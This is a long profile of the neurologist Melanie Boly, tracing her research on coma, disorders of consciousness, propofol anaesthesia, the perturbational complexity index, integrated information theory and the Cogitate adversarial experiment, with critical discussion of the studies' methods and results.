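# Melanie Boly: from coma research in Liège to the neuroscience of consciousness at Wisconsin

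## Medical training in Liège and the move to Madison

Melanie Boly is a Belgian neurologist and neuroscientist who studies how the brain loses consciousness in coma, anaesthesia, sleep and epileptic seizures. She trained in Liège and now works at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where, according to UW Health's *Melanie Boly, MD, PhD*, she is an associate professor of neurology and treats people with epilepsy.

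Boly studied medicine at the University of Liège, where she also took a doctorate in biomedical sciences and completed a first residency in neurology. While in Liège, she held a research fellowship in the Coma Science Group from the FNRS, the science fund of French-speaking Belgium. After the doctorate, she held a postdoctoral fellowship at University College London. In Madison she did a second neurology residency, then a fellowship in neurophysiology and epilepsy. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's faculty page, *Melanie Boly*, and her UW Health hospital biography together confirm the degrees, residencies and later fellowships but give no years. The dates for her medical degree (2005), doctorate (2009) and Wisconsin residency (2013 to 2017) come only from *Melanie Boly, MD, Neurology, Madison, WI*, a profile on Doximity, a professional network for American physicians.

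### The Coma Science Group and its patients

Boly began research as a student. She was third of twenty-five authors on a review of brain function in the vegetative state, published in a Belgian neurology journal in December 2002 (Laureys, Antoine and colleagues, 2002). In February 2004 she was first author of a study in *Archives of Neurology* that measured blood flow in severely injured brains while the patients heard sounds (Boly, Faymonville and colleagues, 2004). If the graduation year listed on Doximity is correct, she did not yet have her medical degree.

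The neurologist Steven Laureys led the group, which worked at Liège's university hospital and its Cyclotron Research Centre. Its main problem was diagnosis. Doctors usually test whether a silent patient is aware by asking for a movement, but patients can fail to move for reasons unrelated to awareness. FNRS News (2021) gave an example in a profile of Aurore Thibaut, a physiotherapist who now directs the group with the neuropsychologist Olivia Gosseries. Spasticity, a permanent tightening of the muscles, can leave patients unable to open a hand or bend an elbow even if they understand the request. The group therefore worked on better bedside examinations and on brain recordings that required no movement. Laureys's papers from 2008 and 2009, as listed by the video journal JoVE, include a French validation of a standard coma examination, a PET study of pain in minimally conscious patients, and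 a test for consciousness in a patient with total locked-in syndrome.

The diagnoses depend on wakefulness and awareness, which normally go together. Laureys charted the states along these two components in 2005, and Thibaut used the chart for teaching in *Quelle conscience dans le coma et les états de conscience altérée*. In coma both are absent, and the patient's eyes stay closed and nothing wakes the patient. Coma is transient, and some patients pass from it into the vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, in which they are awake with open eyes but show only reflex behaviour. A patient in the minimally conscious state shows small, inconsistent but reproducible signs of awareness, such as following an object with the eyes. Locked-in syndrome looks similar at a glance, but the person is awake and fully aware, almost completely paralysed, and often able to communicate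 only by moving the eyes or blinking.

In 2009, Boly, Audrey Vanhaudenhuyse and Laureys published a scheme for distinguishing between disorders of consciousness, which teaching slides from the Coma Science Group reproduce. Eye opening separates the vegetative state from coma. Behaviour beyond reflexes puts a patient in the lower part of the minimally conscious state ("minus"), and a response to command in the upper part ("plus"). Patients leave the minimally conscious state when they can communicate reliably or use objects for their purpose. In PET scans described in the University of Liège's *Coma and disorders of consciousness* (2012), "plus" patients, who followed commands, had higher metabolism in language and motor areas than "minus" patients, who did not.

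### Mentors and methods

Four recording methods recur throughout Boly's work. Positron emission tomography (PET) uses a radioactive tracer to measure blood flow or energy use in each part of the brain. Functional MRI measures the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the voltages that large groups of cortical neurons produce when they are active together. High-density EEG uses up to 256 electrodes instead of about 19. Transcranial magnetic stimulation with EEG (TMS-EEG) measures the cortex's electrical response to a magnetic pulse, so the experimenter knows the exact stimulus and its timing.

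*A conversation with Dr. Melanie Boly* (Thovinakere and Steinkamp, 2025) lists her mentors, who roughly divided these methods among them. Laureys brought the patients and the clinical question. Pierre Maquet, also at Liège, used PET and functional MRI to study the sleeping brain. In 2008 he taught the university's course in functional neuroimaging, while Laureys taught one on the brain responses of comatose patients, according to a colleague's CV on Expertalia.

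According to the World Science Festival's *Mélanie Boly*, a speaker's biography for events in May 2013, Boly worked with Adrian Owen, then in Cambridge, on designing tasks to detect awareness in patients who cannot respond. In one such task, the experimenter asks a patient in a scanner to imagine playing tennis and looks for the activity that healthy people show in the brain's movement-planning areas, so even a patient who cannot move can pass.

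Marcello Massimini, a professor in Milan and a visiting professor in Liège, used TMS-EEG to stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and calculate from the brain's electrical response how well it could integrate information. The University of Liège's *The echo of consciousness* reports that he found connectivity between brain regions had broken down in people in deep sleep. The method doesn't require patients to speak, move or even pay attention, whereas the tennis task does require attention.

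According to the festival, Boly finished her postdoctoral fellowship with Karl Friston of University College London in 2010. Friston developed mathematical methods for using brain recordings to work out how brain regions influence each other, and he and Boly applied them to patients in a vegetative state in a 2011 paper in *Science*.

### Propofol and the first papers with Tononi

Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist in Madison, developed integrated information theory, which identifies an experience with the cause-effect structure of a physical system that acts on itself as a whole. Boly began publishing with him years before she trained as a neurologist there. In *Theoretical approaches to the diagnosis of altered states of consciousness*, Boly, Massimini and Tononi (2009) argued that more brain scans of unresponsive patients would not reliably show who is conscious without a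 theory of how the brain generates experience. They favoured Tononi's theory but conceded that technical and conceptual problems limited its use for measuring consciousness in individual patients.

The joint experiments used propofol, a common anaesthetic. Anaesthesia has an advantage over coma in this research because the brain is healthy and each volunteer can be studied first awake and then unconscious, allowing a comparison within the same person.

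Early results seemed to conflict. *Breakdown of within- and between-network resting state functional magnetic resonance imaging connectivity* (Boveroux, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues, 2010), a Liège study with Boly as last author, found that coordinated activity within and between brain networks broke down as people lost consciousness. In *Propofol anesthesia and sleep* (2011), with Tononi and Boly as the last two authors, Murphy, Bruno and colleagues used high-density EEG and saw slow waves resembling those of sleep, but also a rise in fast gamma activity (25 to 40 cycles per second) that persisted through unconsciousness. Gamma activity at the front and back of the cingulate cortex, on the inner face of the hemispheres, was more closely coupled than in wakefulness, though this kind of measure does not show which region drives the other.

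Boly, Moran and colleagues (2012), in *Connectivity changes underlying spectral EEG changes during propofol-induced loss of consciousness*, went back to the same recordings to find out. Tononi, Laureys and Friston were co-authors. Eight volunteers, averaging 22 years old, had received propofol in steps while 256 electrodes recorded their EEG. At each step the experimenters told them to squeeze a hand. A slow but clear response counted as sedation, and no response as loss of consciousness. Propofol in the blood averaged about 1.9 micrograms per millilitre during sedation and 3.9 during unconsciousness.

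The analysis used Friston's dynamic causal modelling. The researcher builds a small network of simulated neural populations, with equations for how each one affects the others, and a program adjusts the strength of the connections until the network reproduces the frequencies in the real recording. Rival networks then compete on a score, the negative free energy:

F = ln p(y | m) − KL[ q(θ) ‖ p(θ | y, m) ]

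Here y is the recording, m is the model, θ is the set of model parameters, including connection strengths, and q(θ) is the program's estimate of those parameters. The first term is the log of the probability that the model assigns to the data. The second is the gap between the estimate and the true distribution of the parameters given the data, and it is never negative. F therefore never exceeds the first term, and increasing F narrows the gap and produces a number for comparing models.

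Boly and her co-authors compared three networks, each with a frontal and a parietal region connected in both directions. The first had only these two regions. The second added a single thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) that served both, and the third, the most complex, added a separate thalamic region for each. The network with the shared thalamus had the highest posterior probability, at 92 per cent.

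The thalamus became more excitable under mild sedation and stayed at that level after loss of consciousness, following the same pattern as the fast rhythms. Backward connections, from frontal to parietal cortex, weakened only with loss of consciousness (p = 0.036 after correction for multiple tests). Forward connections and those from the thalamus to the cortex persisted. This was the main finding, and it suggested that propofol disrupts communication between cortical areas directly and that an active thalamus is not enough to keep a person conscious.

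The result is neat, but it comes from eight people and two brain regions. Boly and colleagues did not record from the thalamus but used the model to infer its activity, and they acknowledged that the inferred source might partly reflect the brainstem. Backward connections also weakened in the network without a thalamus (p = 0.022), so that finding does not depend on the inference. A deeper limitation is that dynamic causal modelling can only rank the models a researcher supplies.

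Later work supports the finding that cortical communication fails, but suggests that the loss of front-to-back influence is one part of a wider breakdown. Pullon, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Granger Causality of the Electroencephalogram Reveals Abrupt Global Loss of Cortical Information*, gave propofol slowly to 16 adults and calculated how well the past of one EEG signal helped to predict another. Around the moment when people stopped responding, this influence dropped abruptly across the whole cortex. In the slow delta band, where the change was largest, the median fell from 0.15 to 0.06. This technique does not model the underlying neurons, so its result does not flatly contradict the earlier one. But *The perioperative sensory–cognitive interface*, a review of October 2026, also cites recordings from inside the cortex in which propofol uncoupled top-down from bottom-up signals and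 impaired communication in both directions.

### A second residency

The 2012 paper still gave Boly's address as Liège. By May 2013, the World Science Festival described her as a research fellow of both the FNRS and Wisconsin, working with Tononi at Madison's Center for Sleep and Consciousness. It also said she had worked with Laureys for eleven years, which goes back to 2002 and the review of the vegetative state. She kept her ties to Liège at first. *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* (Boly, Seth and colleagues, 2013), published that October, lists Wisconsin's neurology department and the Center first, followed by the Coma Science Group.

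The neurology affiliation is consistent with the residency start date on Doximity. Boly had already completed a residency in Belgium, but American states and specialty boards have generally required foreign-trained doctors to train again in North America before they can practise as specialists. Doximity lists a Wisconsin medical licence from 2015. She is now board certified in neurology in Europe and the United States.

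Boly continued her research alongside her hospital work. In 2013 she and Tononi received a Tom Slick Award from the Mind Science Foundation, which funds basic research on consciousness. Doximity lists Boly as principal investigator, while the Mind Science Foundation's *2013 Tom Slick Research Awards in Consciousness* (2013) lists Tononi first. Their project aimed to develop a practical stand-in for integrated information, a quantity from Tononi's theory. They proposed to simulate organisms evolving in a complex world and study how well the organisms' internal activity came to match that world. They would then test the idea on people by predicting how brain activity differs when someone looks at meaningful scenes rather than random visual noise.

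In 2016, near the end of her residency, Boly received the University of Wisconsin's Medical Student Teaching Award and the American Epilepsy Society's Young Investigator Award. The Young Investigator Award goes to 20 researchers a year. In the previous round, the society chose them from more than 1,200 abstracts, according to Texas Children's (2015), in *Two neurologists, pharmacist receive AES Young Investigator Award*.

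By then epilepsy was becoming her clinical specialty. After her residency, she did a fellowship in neurophysiology and epilepsy at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. According to the university, its epilepsy fellows learn to use PET, functional MRI and neuropsychological testing. She had already used PET and functional MRI in Liège to look for signs of awareness. She completed her training with certification in epilepsy from the American Board of Psychiatry and Neurology.

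## Brain studies of patients who survive coma

Between October 2005 and January 2007, two members of the Coma Science Group examined 103 people with severe brain injuries in Belgian hospitals and rehabilitation centres. The patients' medical teams, who saw them every day, had already diagnosed them. Schnakers, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2009) compared the teams' diagnoses with those from the examinations in *Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state*. Boly was fifth of the eight authors and helped to draft the paper.

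The medical teams considered 44 of the patients vegetative. The researchers examined them with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, a standard bedside test of hearing, vision, movement, speech, communication and arousal. They found signs of awareness in 18 of the 44 (41 per cent). The medical teams could not agree about another 18 patients, and 16 of those showed signs of awareness.

In eight of the 18 misdiagnosed patients, the only sign of consciousness was a purposeful eye movement, such as fixing on an object or following it, which is easy to miss. Misdiagnosis seemed more common long after the injury (14 of 29 patients) than in the first weeks (4 of 15). The paper reports that difference as significant, but a standard chi-squared test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.17, so it may be due to chance.

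The examiners knew the medical team's diagnosis beforehand, which could have biased them towards finding awareness. The scale reduces this risk somewhat, because an examiner can score a response to command only if the patient produces it in three trials out of four. The examiners also saw each patient only once, and awareness in these patients fluctuates, so they may have missed some signs of it. The overall misdiagnosis rate is close to the 37 to 43 per cent in earlier studies. In *Clinical application of recommendations for neurobehavioral assessment in disorders of consciousness*, Murtaugh and Shapiro Rosenbaum (2023) still put misdiagnosis at up to 40 per cent where doctors rely on informal examination. A wrong diagnosis can affect whether a patient receives pain relief, and whether doctors and family decide to withdraw treatment.

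### Pain and hidden awareness

*Perception of pain in the minimally conscious state with PET activation* (Boly, Faymonville and colleagues, 2008) compared five minimally conscious patients with 15 vegetative patients and 15 healthy volunteers. The researchers applied electrical pulses to a nerve at the wrist, at an intensity the volunteers rated as highly unpleasant to painful, and recorded the brain's response with PET.

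In an earlier study of the vegetative patients, the group had found responses only in the brainstem, the thalamus and the primary somatosensory cortex, where signals from the body first reach the cortex. In the minimally conscious patients, activity also reached the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and parts of the frontal and parietal lobes, as it did in the volunteers. The active volume was about a third of the volunteers' (1,471 voxels, or small cubes of the image, against 4,395), but no region responded significantly less than in the volunteers. Boly and colleagues concluded that minimally conscious patients may well feel pain and need painkillers. No guidelines for treating their pain existed at the time.

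With only five patients, the failure to find a region that responded more weakly is poor evidence that their responses were normal. The comparison with the vegetative group is more convincing because the researchers found differences across the whole cortical pain network. Neither comparison can establish what a patient feels, but the clinical advice doesn't depend on that certainty, since leaving real pain untreated usually does more harm than giving an unnecessary painkiller.

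In their imagery studies, Boly and Adrian Owen looked for something closer to an answer from the patient. Boly was first author of the 2007 paper that developed the two tasks in healthy volunteers, the tennis task and one in which people imagined walking through their own home. According to Thonnard, Boly and colleagues (2011), in *La neuro-imagerie*, tennis activated the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movement, and the walk activated parietal and parahippocampal regions. Every volunteer showed the same two patterns. This consistency was essential for diagnosis because a doctor has to interpret one patient's scan rather than a group average.

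Owen's group had already used both tasks with a patient, in a 2006 paper in *Science* with Boly as third author. According to Scientific American's *Is Anybody in There?*, the patient was 23 and had shown no sign of awareness in the five months before the scan. Her brain responded normally to speech, but that might have been automatic, so the researchers asked her to imagine the tennis and the walk. The expected regions became active each time.

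According to the British Psychological Society, the neurologist Lionel Naccache cautioned that this woman's result might not apply to most vegetative patients because she had relatively little brain damage. He also asked why she made no deliberate movements if she was conscious and her motor pathways were intact. Other critics suggested that the words of the instructions might have triggered the brain activity without awareness. Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007), with Boly again third author, presented further data against that explanation in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*. A few months after the scan, the woman began to show behavioural signs of a minimally conscious state. This fits the view that she had been aware, but it cannot prove that she was aware on the day of the scan.

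In 2010 the Liège and Cambridge groups reported results from 54 patients in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with Boly as fourth author. Five patients, two of them vegetative and three minimally conscious, could produce the right brain activity on request. One of the five then answered simple questions by imagining tennis for "yes" and the walk through the house for "no". Success is strong evidence of awareness, but failure is much harder to interpret, because a conscious patient may be deaf, drowsy, or unable to understand or remember the instructions.

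### The unexpected-tone test

Boly was the first of ten authors, and Karl Friston the last, on a 2011 paper in *Science* that used a test requiring no cooperation from the patient. Frontal and parietal activity had long seemed a promising sign of awareness, but other researchers had found it even when people were unaware of a stimulus. Boly and her co-authors therefore looked at how brain regions influenced each other, and predicted that influence from higher to lower regions would track consciousness more closely.

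The researchers recorded EEG from 22 healthy volunteers, 13 minimally conscious patients and eight vegetative patients. According to MDedge's *Tool May Differentiate Vegetative From Minimally-Conscious States*, the participants were aged 16 to 83, and the patients had several kinds of injury. The researchers chose a mixed group to look for a defect common to all the vegetative patients, whatever had caused their condition.

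Each participant heard a tone repeat many times and then change to a different tone, which also repeated. A new tone is unexpected at first but becomes familiar after several repetitions. The researchers compared the brain's response to the first presentation with its response to the eleventh. Because the two sounds are physically identical, any difference must come from what the brain has learned about the sequence.

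In healthy people, the unexpected tone produces an additional negative voltage, the mismatch negativity. It peaked at 170 milliseconds in the volunteers and 175 in the minimally conscious patients. The volunteers also showed a strong later response at about 250 milliseconds. As a group, the vegetative patients showed only an early difference, at about 55 milliseconds, so sound still reached their cortex.

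Several faults could remove a late response, and the signal from a scalp electrode does not show which one is responsible. Boly and her co-authors therefore used dynamic causal modelling, the method she later applied to propofol. They built 11 candidate networks. The smallest contained only the auditory cortex on each side, which received the input from the ears. Larger ones added the superior temporal cortex on each side, and the largest added a frontal region. Some networks had only forward connections, from sensory areas towards the frontal lobe, while others also had backward ones.

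As in the propofol study, a program fitted each network to each person's recordings and scored it. To compare networks across a group, the researchers used the exceedance probability:

φₖ = P(rₖ > rⱼ for every other network j | data)

Here rₖ is the share of people in the wider population whose brain responses network k describes best, so φₖ is the probability, given the recordings, that network k is the most common.

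In each of the three groups, the best networks included the frontal region and had connections in both directions. The frontal cortex thus still took part in the response of vegetative patients. The researchers then compared the groups on the strength of each connection in the most complete network. Only the backward connection from the frontal to the superior temporal cortex differed significantly (p = 0.012 after correction for multiple tests). It was weaker in vegetative patients than in volunteers (p = 0.002) or minimally conscious patients (p = 0.001), and the minimally conscious patients did not differ significantly from the volunteers.

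In SINC's *Las conexiones neuronales marcan la diferencia* (2011), Marta Garrido, the second author, gave reading as an everyday example of backward influence, since how we take in a text depends on how attentively we read it. In a more technical interpretation from Friston's work, higher regions continually predict sensory input and lower regions signal the errors. On this view, vegetative patients receive sounds but cannot form the higher-level predictions that would make sense of them. Boly and her co-authors suggested that their method might become a bedside test, but acknowledged that the weak connection could be either a cause or a consequence of losing consciousness.

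### The dispute over the 2011 result

That December, *Science* published *Comment on "preserved feedforward but impaired top-down processes"*, in which Jean-Rémi King, Tristan Bekinschtein and Stanislas Dehaene pointed to inconsistencies in the recordings, including the failure to reproduce the classic mismatch negativity. They argued that the conclusions needed better data, better statistics and better estimates of where in the brain the signals came from. Dehaene is a leading proponent of the global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central part. The 2011 finding suited that theory quite well, so theoretical rivalry probably doesn't explain the criticism.

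In *Response to Comment on “Preserved Feedforward But Impaired Top-Down Processes”* (2011), Boly, Garrido and colleagues argued that the missing mismatch negativity did not show that the recordings were bad, because the studies they cited had found it in only about 10 to 25 per cent of patients. Other results support this argument. *Preserved oscillatory response but lack of mismatch negativity* (2011) reported it in two of 16 vegetative patients, and in only 11 of 15 healthy people. *Narrative Review*, a 2021 survey of EEG in disorders of consciousness, collected rates for mixed groups of patients that range from two in 19 to every patient in the study.

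Their defence of the sample size was weaker. They argued that an abnormality common to all vegetative patients should be visible in eight, and that an effect that took 50 patients to detect would be too small to help with diagnosis. Very large samples can make trivial effects significant, but small samples produce unreliable estimates, and those that pass a significance test tend to exaggerate the real effect. They also said that random noise could not explain a significant difference between groups. A systematic distortion still could, for example if brain damage made the sources of the signals harder to locate in vegetative patients than in anyone else. They had used each patient's own anatomy to reduce this problem.

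The most important exchange concerned the forward connections, which the paper's title described as preserved. The original test had found no significant difference in them between groups, but a small study can easily miss a real difference. In their reply, Boly and colleagues accepted that from this test "we can say nothing about the forward connections". They also ran a new test of whether vegetative patients had lost more backward than forward influence, compared with volunteers, but the result was not significant.

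They also reported that, among the vegetative patients alone, a network with forward but no backward frontal connections scored better than the complete network, with a probability of 80 per cent. That is suggestive, but it leaves a one in five chance that the complete network was better. The exchange therefore cast more doubt on the claim that forward influence was intact than on the evidence that backward influence was weakened. They wrote that both directions probably matter for consciousness.

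Later studies partly support the finding about the backward connection. *Lateral frontoparietal effective connectivity differentiates and predicts state of consciousness* (2024) applied dynamic causal modelling to EEG from patients with traumatic injuries. Vegetative patients whose PET scans agreed with their diagnosis had much weaker backward influence from the frontal to the parietal cortex in the left hemisphere than healthy people did. This connection differs from the one in the 2011 paper but runs in the same direction. *Impaired consciousness is linked to changes in effective connectivity* (2015), by Crone and colleagues, used functional MRI and instead found the main change in the posterior cingulate cortex, towards the back of the brain. The results are hard to compare directly because the two methods measure different signals and their models rest on different assumptions.

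A weak backward connection is also not specific to unconsciousness. *A Predictive Coding Perspective on Mismatch Negativity Impairment in Schizophrenia* describes an experiment by Dima and colleagues that used the same kind of tone sequence. The backward connection from the right frontal to the right temporal cortex differed between people with schizophrenia and healthy volunteers. People with schizophrenia are conscious, so a doctor could not diagnose a vegetative state from a change in this connection alone.

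Researchers still use the tone test and the modelling method. In *Alzheimer's disease and its progression reduce pyramidal cell gain and connectivity* (2025), the models reproduced the recorded responses closely, with average correlations between 0.84 and 0.88. In disorders of consciousness, however, not all recent results point to the frontal lobe. *Source-resolved electroencephalogram microstates reveal opposing prefrontal-posterior dynamics and a candidate temporal-to-precuneus pathway* (2026) compared 17 vegetative with 16 minimally conscious patients by sorting their EEG into brief, recurring patterns of activity. A right prefrontal pattern was stronger in the vegetative patients, and a pattern at the back of the brain was more frequent in the minimally conscious patients. This does not refute the 2011 finding, since a region can be active without influencing others. The researchers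 also looked for differences in information flow between regions, but their best candidate, from the right temporal lobe to the precuneus at the back of the brain, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

### The perturbational complexity index

Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), with Boly as fourth author, studied the same patients in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. They stimulated the cortex directly with TMS-EEG instead of playing a sound. They reasoned that a conscious brain must be integrated, with its parts affecting one another, and differentiated, with those parts responding in different ways. This idea is closely linked to the theory of Tononi, who was a co-author.

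The calculation begins with many magnetic pulses to the same spot, about 150 in the published example. The researchers average the EEG responses and estimate which parts of the cortex produced them. They then build a grid in which each row is a place in the cortex and each column is a moment in the first 300 milliseconds. A square contains 1 if activity there is significantly above the background, and 0 otherwise. Finally, they compress the grid with a Lempel-Ziv algorithm, from the same family of methods that computers use to make ZIP files. The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is

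PCI = c · log₂(N) / (N · H)

where c is the number of distinct patterns that the algorithm finds, N is the number of squares, and H is the entropy of the grid, which depends on the proportion of ones. Dividing by N and H corrects for the size of the grid and the total amount of activity, so a large response does not automatically produce a high score.

If the response stays near the magnet, most of the grid is empty, so it compresses well. If the whole cortex responds in the same way, the grid is full but repetitive, so it also compresses well. Both patterns appeared in one volunteer during non-REM sleep. A weaker pulse produced a brief local response and a PCI of 0.21, while a stronger one set off a slow wave across the cortex and gave a PCI of 0.23. The same person scored 0.51 when awake.

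The full study covered 32 healthy people and 20 patients with brain injuries. Casali and colleagues reported these ranges:

| Condition | PCI |
|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 0.44–0.67 |
| Non-REM sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| Deep sedation with midazolam | 0.23–0.31 |
| Propofol anaesthesia | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon anaesthesia | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 0.32–0.49 |
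| Locked-in syndrome | 0.51–0.62 |

One volunteer scored 0.46 in REM sleep and reported a dream on waking. A dreamer is cut off from the outside world and barely moves, so this result suggests that the index tracks experience rather than responsiveness, although it comes from one person.

In healthy people, the gap between scores for full wakefulness and unconsciousness was wide, with none between 0.31 and 0.44. Among patients the gap was very narrow, with a highest vegetative score of 0.31 and a lowest minimally conscious score of 0.32, and only six patients were vegetative. According to the University of Liège, the researchers also left out patients with an uncertain diagnosis. That was sensible for a first test, which needed cases with a known answer, but those are the patients for whom doctors most need a new measure.

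Marcello Massimini's group published a larger test in 2016, with Boly again among the co-authors. They first chose a cut-off that perfectly separated conscious from unconscious states in people who could later report whether they had experienced anything. The cut-off then identified 94.7 per cent of patients in a minimally conscious state, and it put nine of 43 vegetative patients in the conscious range. These nine may have had experiences, but the researchers had no independent way to check because the patients could neither respond at the time nor report afterwards.

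Doctors still lack a settled alternative to the bedside examination. *Source-resolved electroencephalogram microstates reveal opposing prefrontal-posterior dynamics and a candidate temporal-to-precuneus pathway* (2026) describes objective markers of consciousness as "urgently needed". The paper's best measure would correctly rank a random pair of patients, one vegetative and one minimally conscious, about 81 per cent of the time. The researchers have tested it only on the 33 patients in whom they found it.

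## Integrated information theory, its tests and conscious machines

The perturbational complexity index draws on only part of integrated information theory (IIT). In principle, the full theory would let a scientist work out whether any physical system is conscious, how conscious it is and what its experience is like.

In a 2016 review in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, Tononi, Boly, Massimini and Christof Koch used the theory to explain why parts of the cerebral cortex can support consciousness while the cerebellum cannot. In 2023 Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues published the theory's current mathematical version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. Boly was the ninth of sixteen authors.

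### From experience to physical structure

In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) take experience as given, list the properties that every experience must have, and infer what a physical system must be like to have them. Neuroscientists usually start with the brain instead and ask how it produces experience.

Tononi and Boly list five properties of every experience, which they call axioms: it exists for the person who has it, is specific, is a single whole, has definite limits, and has an internal structure. For example, someone looking at a bedroom sees the left and right sides together, and the view stops at the edge of the visual field. They then translate each axiom into a requirement about cause and effect, so that a conscious system must affect itself, in a specific way, as one whole with definite borders and internal structure.

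To find such a system, a researcher would take a set of units, such as neurons, and calculate how much information its present state gives about its own past and future states. The researcher would then divide the set where the division makes the least difference, and calculate how much of that information the separate parts cannot account for. This amount is the system integrated information, φₛ, which is zero if the parts do not interact. Any neuron belongs to many overlapping sets, and according to IIT only the set with the highest φₛ is conscious. Tononi and Boly call this set a complex.

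The last step is to describe the complex from the inside. Some groups of units within it have causes and effects that their parts do not have separately; these are "distinctions". Where the causes or effects of distinctions overlap, they form "relations". Together they make up the cause-effect structure, and their φ values add up to a total:

Φ = Σ φ(distinctions) + Σ φ(relations)

A complex of n two-state units can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions and 2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1 relations. For five units, the maximums are 31 distinctions and more than two billion relations.

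According to IIT, an experience is identical to this structure. Its form determines what the experience is like, and Φ determines how much consciousness there is. The best-developed example is the feeling of space. Much of the visual cortex resembles a grid in which neurons connect to their neighbours. Groups of neighbouring neurons can contain one another, overlap or merge, as patches of the visual field do. Tononi and Boly argue that this is why space feels extended.

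The match is ingenious, but it doesn't establish the identity. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood* that someone would still have to prove that no other formula fits the same axioms.

### The front or the back of the cortex

Based on the theory, Tononi and Boly expect the conscious complex to lie mainly at the back of the cortex. Neurons there form a dense lattice, which should give a high φₛ. Much of the prefrontal cortex seems to consist of loosely connected modules, so dividing it between modules would destroy little integrated information.

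Boly, Massimini and colleagues argued for the same region from clinical and imaging evidence in *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front or in the Back…* (2017). People with severe prefrontal damage can remain awake and aware. Damage at the back can remove part of experience. According to Tononi and Boly, some people with extensive damage to the visual cortex lose half of visual space and do not notice anything missing.

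The imaging evidence depends on separating experience from reporting it. In binocular rivalry, each eye sees a different picture and perception switches between them. If people press a button at each switch, frontal activity may reflect the decision to press, so researchers can instead track the switches through eye movements. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* reports that in such experiments, the signal for conscious perception appeared to come from the back of the brain. Tononi's group also cited its research on dreaming, when people have experiences without reporting them at the time.

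Boly and her co-authors concluded that evidence for a direct role of most prefrontal regions in the content of experience was "missing or unclear". *Approaching the nature of consciousness through a phenomenal analysis of early vision* notes possible exceptions, including frontal areas that may contribute feelings of reflection or value.

Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau replied in a companion article, *Should a Few Null Findings Falsify Prefrontal Theories of Conscious Perception?* They argued that the prefrontal cortex is essential to subjective experience and that experiments without reports have their own confounding factors. *Frontal and parietal lobes play crucial roles in understanding the disorder of consciousness* explains that some researchers also dispute the lesion evidence, because they think the damage in these patients spared the frontal structures that matter.

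Boly's position also needs reconciling with her 2011 *Science* paper, which linked the vegetative state to weaker influence from the frontal cortex. Both could be right if frontal feedback helps the back of the cortex function without adding anything to experience, but the 2011 data do not show this.

More recent evidence favours her view of where in the brain consciousness arises, though it doesn't favour IIT in particular. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a July 2026 review of recordings from inside the human skull, describes results broadly consistent with perceptual consciousness having its basis in sensory cortex beyond the primary areas. Those results also fit recurrent processing theory, which attributes perception to feedback between sensory areas.

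### The Cogitate experiment

Experiments of this kind had rarely changed anyone's mind. According to Quanta Magazine, a survey of more than 400 consciousness experiments found that an experiment's design alone largely predicted which theory it would support. In 2018 the Templeton World Charity Foundation and Koch brought rival theorists together in Seattle to plan an adversarial collaboration, in which both sides would agree beforehand on the experiments and what each result would mean. Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts led the project, called Cogitate. Tononi, Boly and Koch represented IIT, and Stanislas Dehaene represented the global neuronal workspace theory.

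Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, including Boly, published the results in *Nature* in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They tested 256 people: 120 with functional MRI, 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, and 34 with electrodes inside the skull. Participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds while watching for a few target images. The researchers focused on images that were irrelevant to the task, because brain activity in response to them would be less likely to reflect a decision or report.

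The two sides had agreed on these predictions:

| Question | IIT | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Best at the back; adding prefrontal activity does not help | In the prefrontal cortex as well |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture is visible, at the back | Short prefrontal bursts when the picture appears and disappears |
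| Which areas become synchronised? | Early and higher visual areas, throughout | Higher visual areas and prefrontal cortex, briefly |

A program could distinguish faces from objects using recordings from inside the skull, with more than 95 per cent accuracy for the back of the cortex and about 70 per cent for the prefrontal cortex. Both theories passed that test. But the program could identify which way a face was pointing only from recordings of the back of the cortex. This was a problem for the workspace theory, since people can see which way a face is pointing. The result mattered less for IIT because the two sides had agreed that this prediction was not critical to it.

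In the test of timing, 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was visible, as the IIT side had predicted. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted bursts at both the picture's appearance and its disappearance, though many responded when it appeared. IIT's success was limited, however, because only eight of 53 face-selective electrodes showed sustained activity, and information about a face's direction faded after half a second.

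IIT failed most clearly on synchronisation. The theorists had predicted that fast gamma rhythms in early visual cortex would stay synchronised with those in areas selective for faces or objects. Ferrante and colleagues found only brief synchronisation at lower frequencies, and most of it arose because both areas were responding to the same picture. The workspace theory also failed on this measure, but a second measure, based on signal strength, did show a connection between the prefrontal cortex and the face and object areas at the expected time.

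The theorists were supposed to stay out of data collection and analysis. But according to ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Boly was principal investigator at the Wisconsin site for the electrode recordings and advised on methods. Her role is a small flaw in the design, but it isn't a reason to distrust the results, because two other researchers collected the Wisconsin data and other teams did the analysis.

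### Four verdicts

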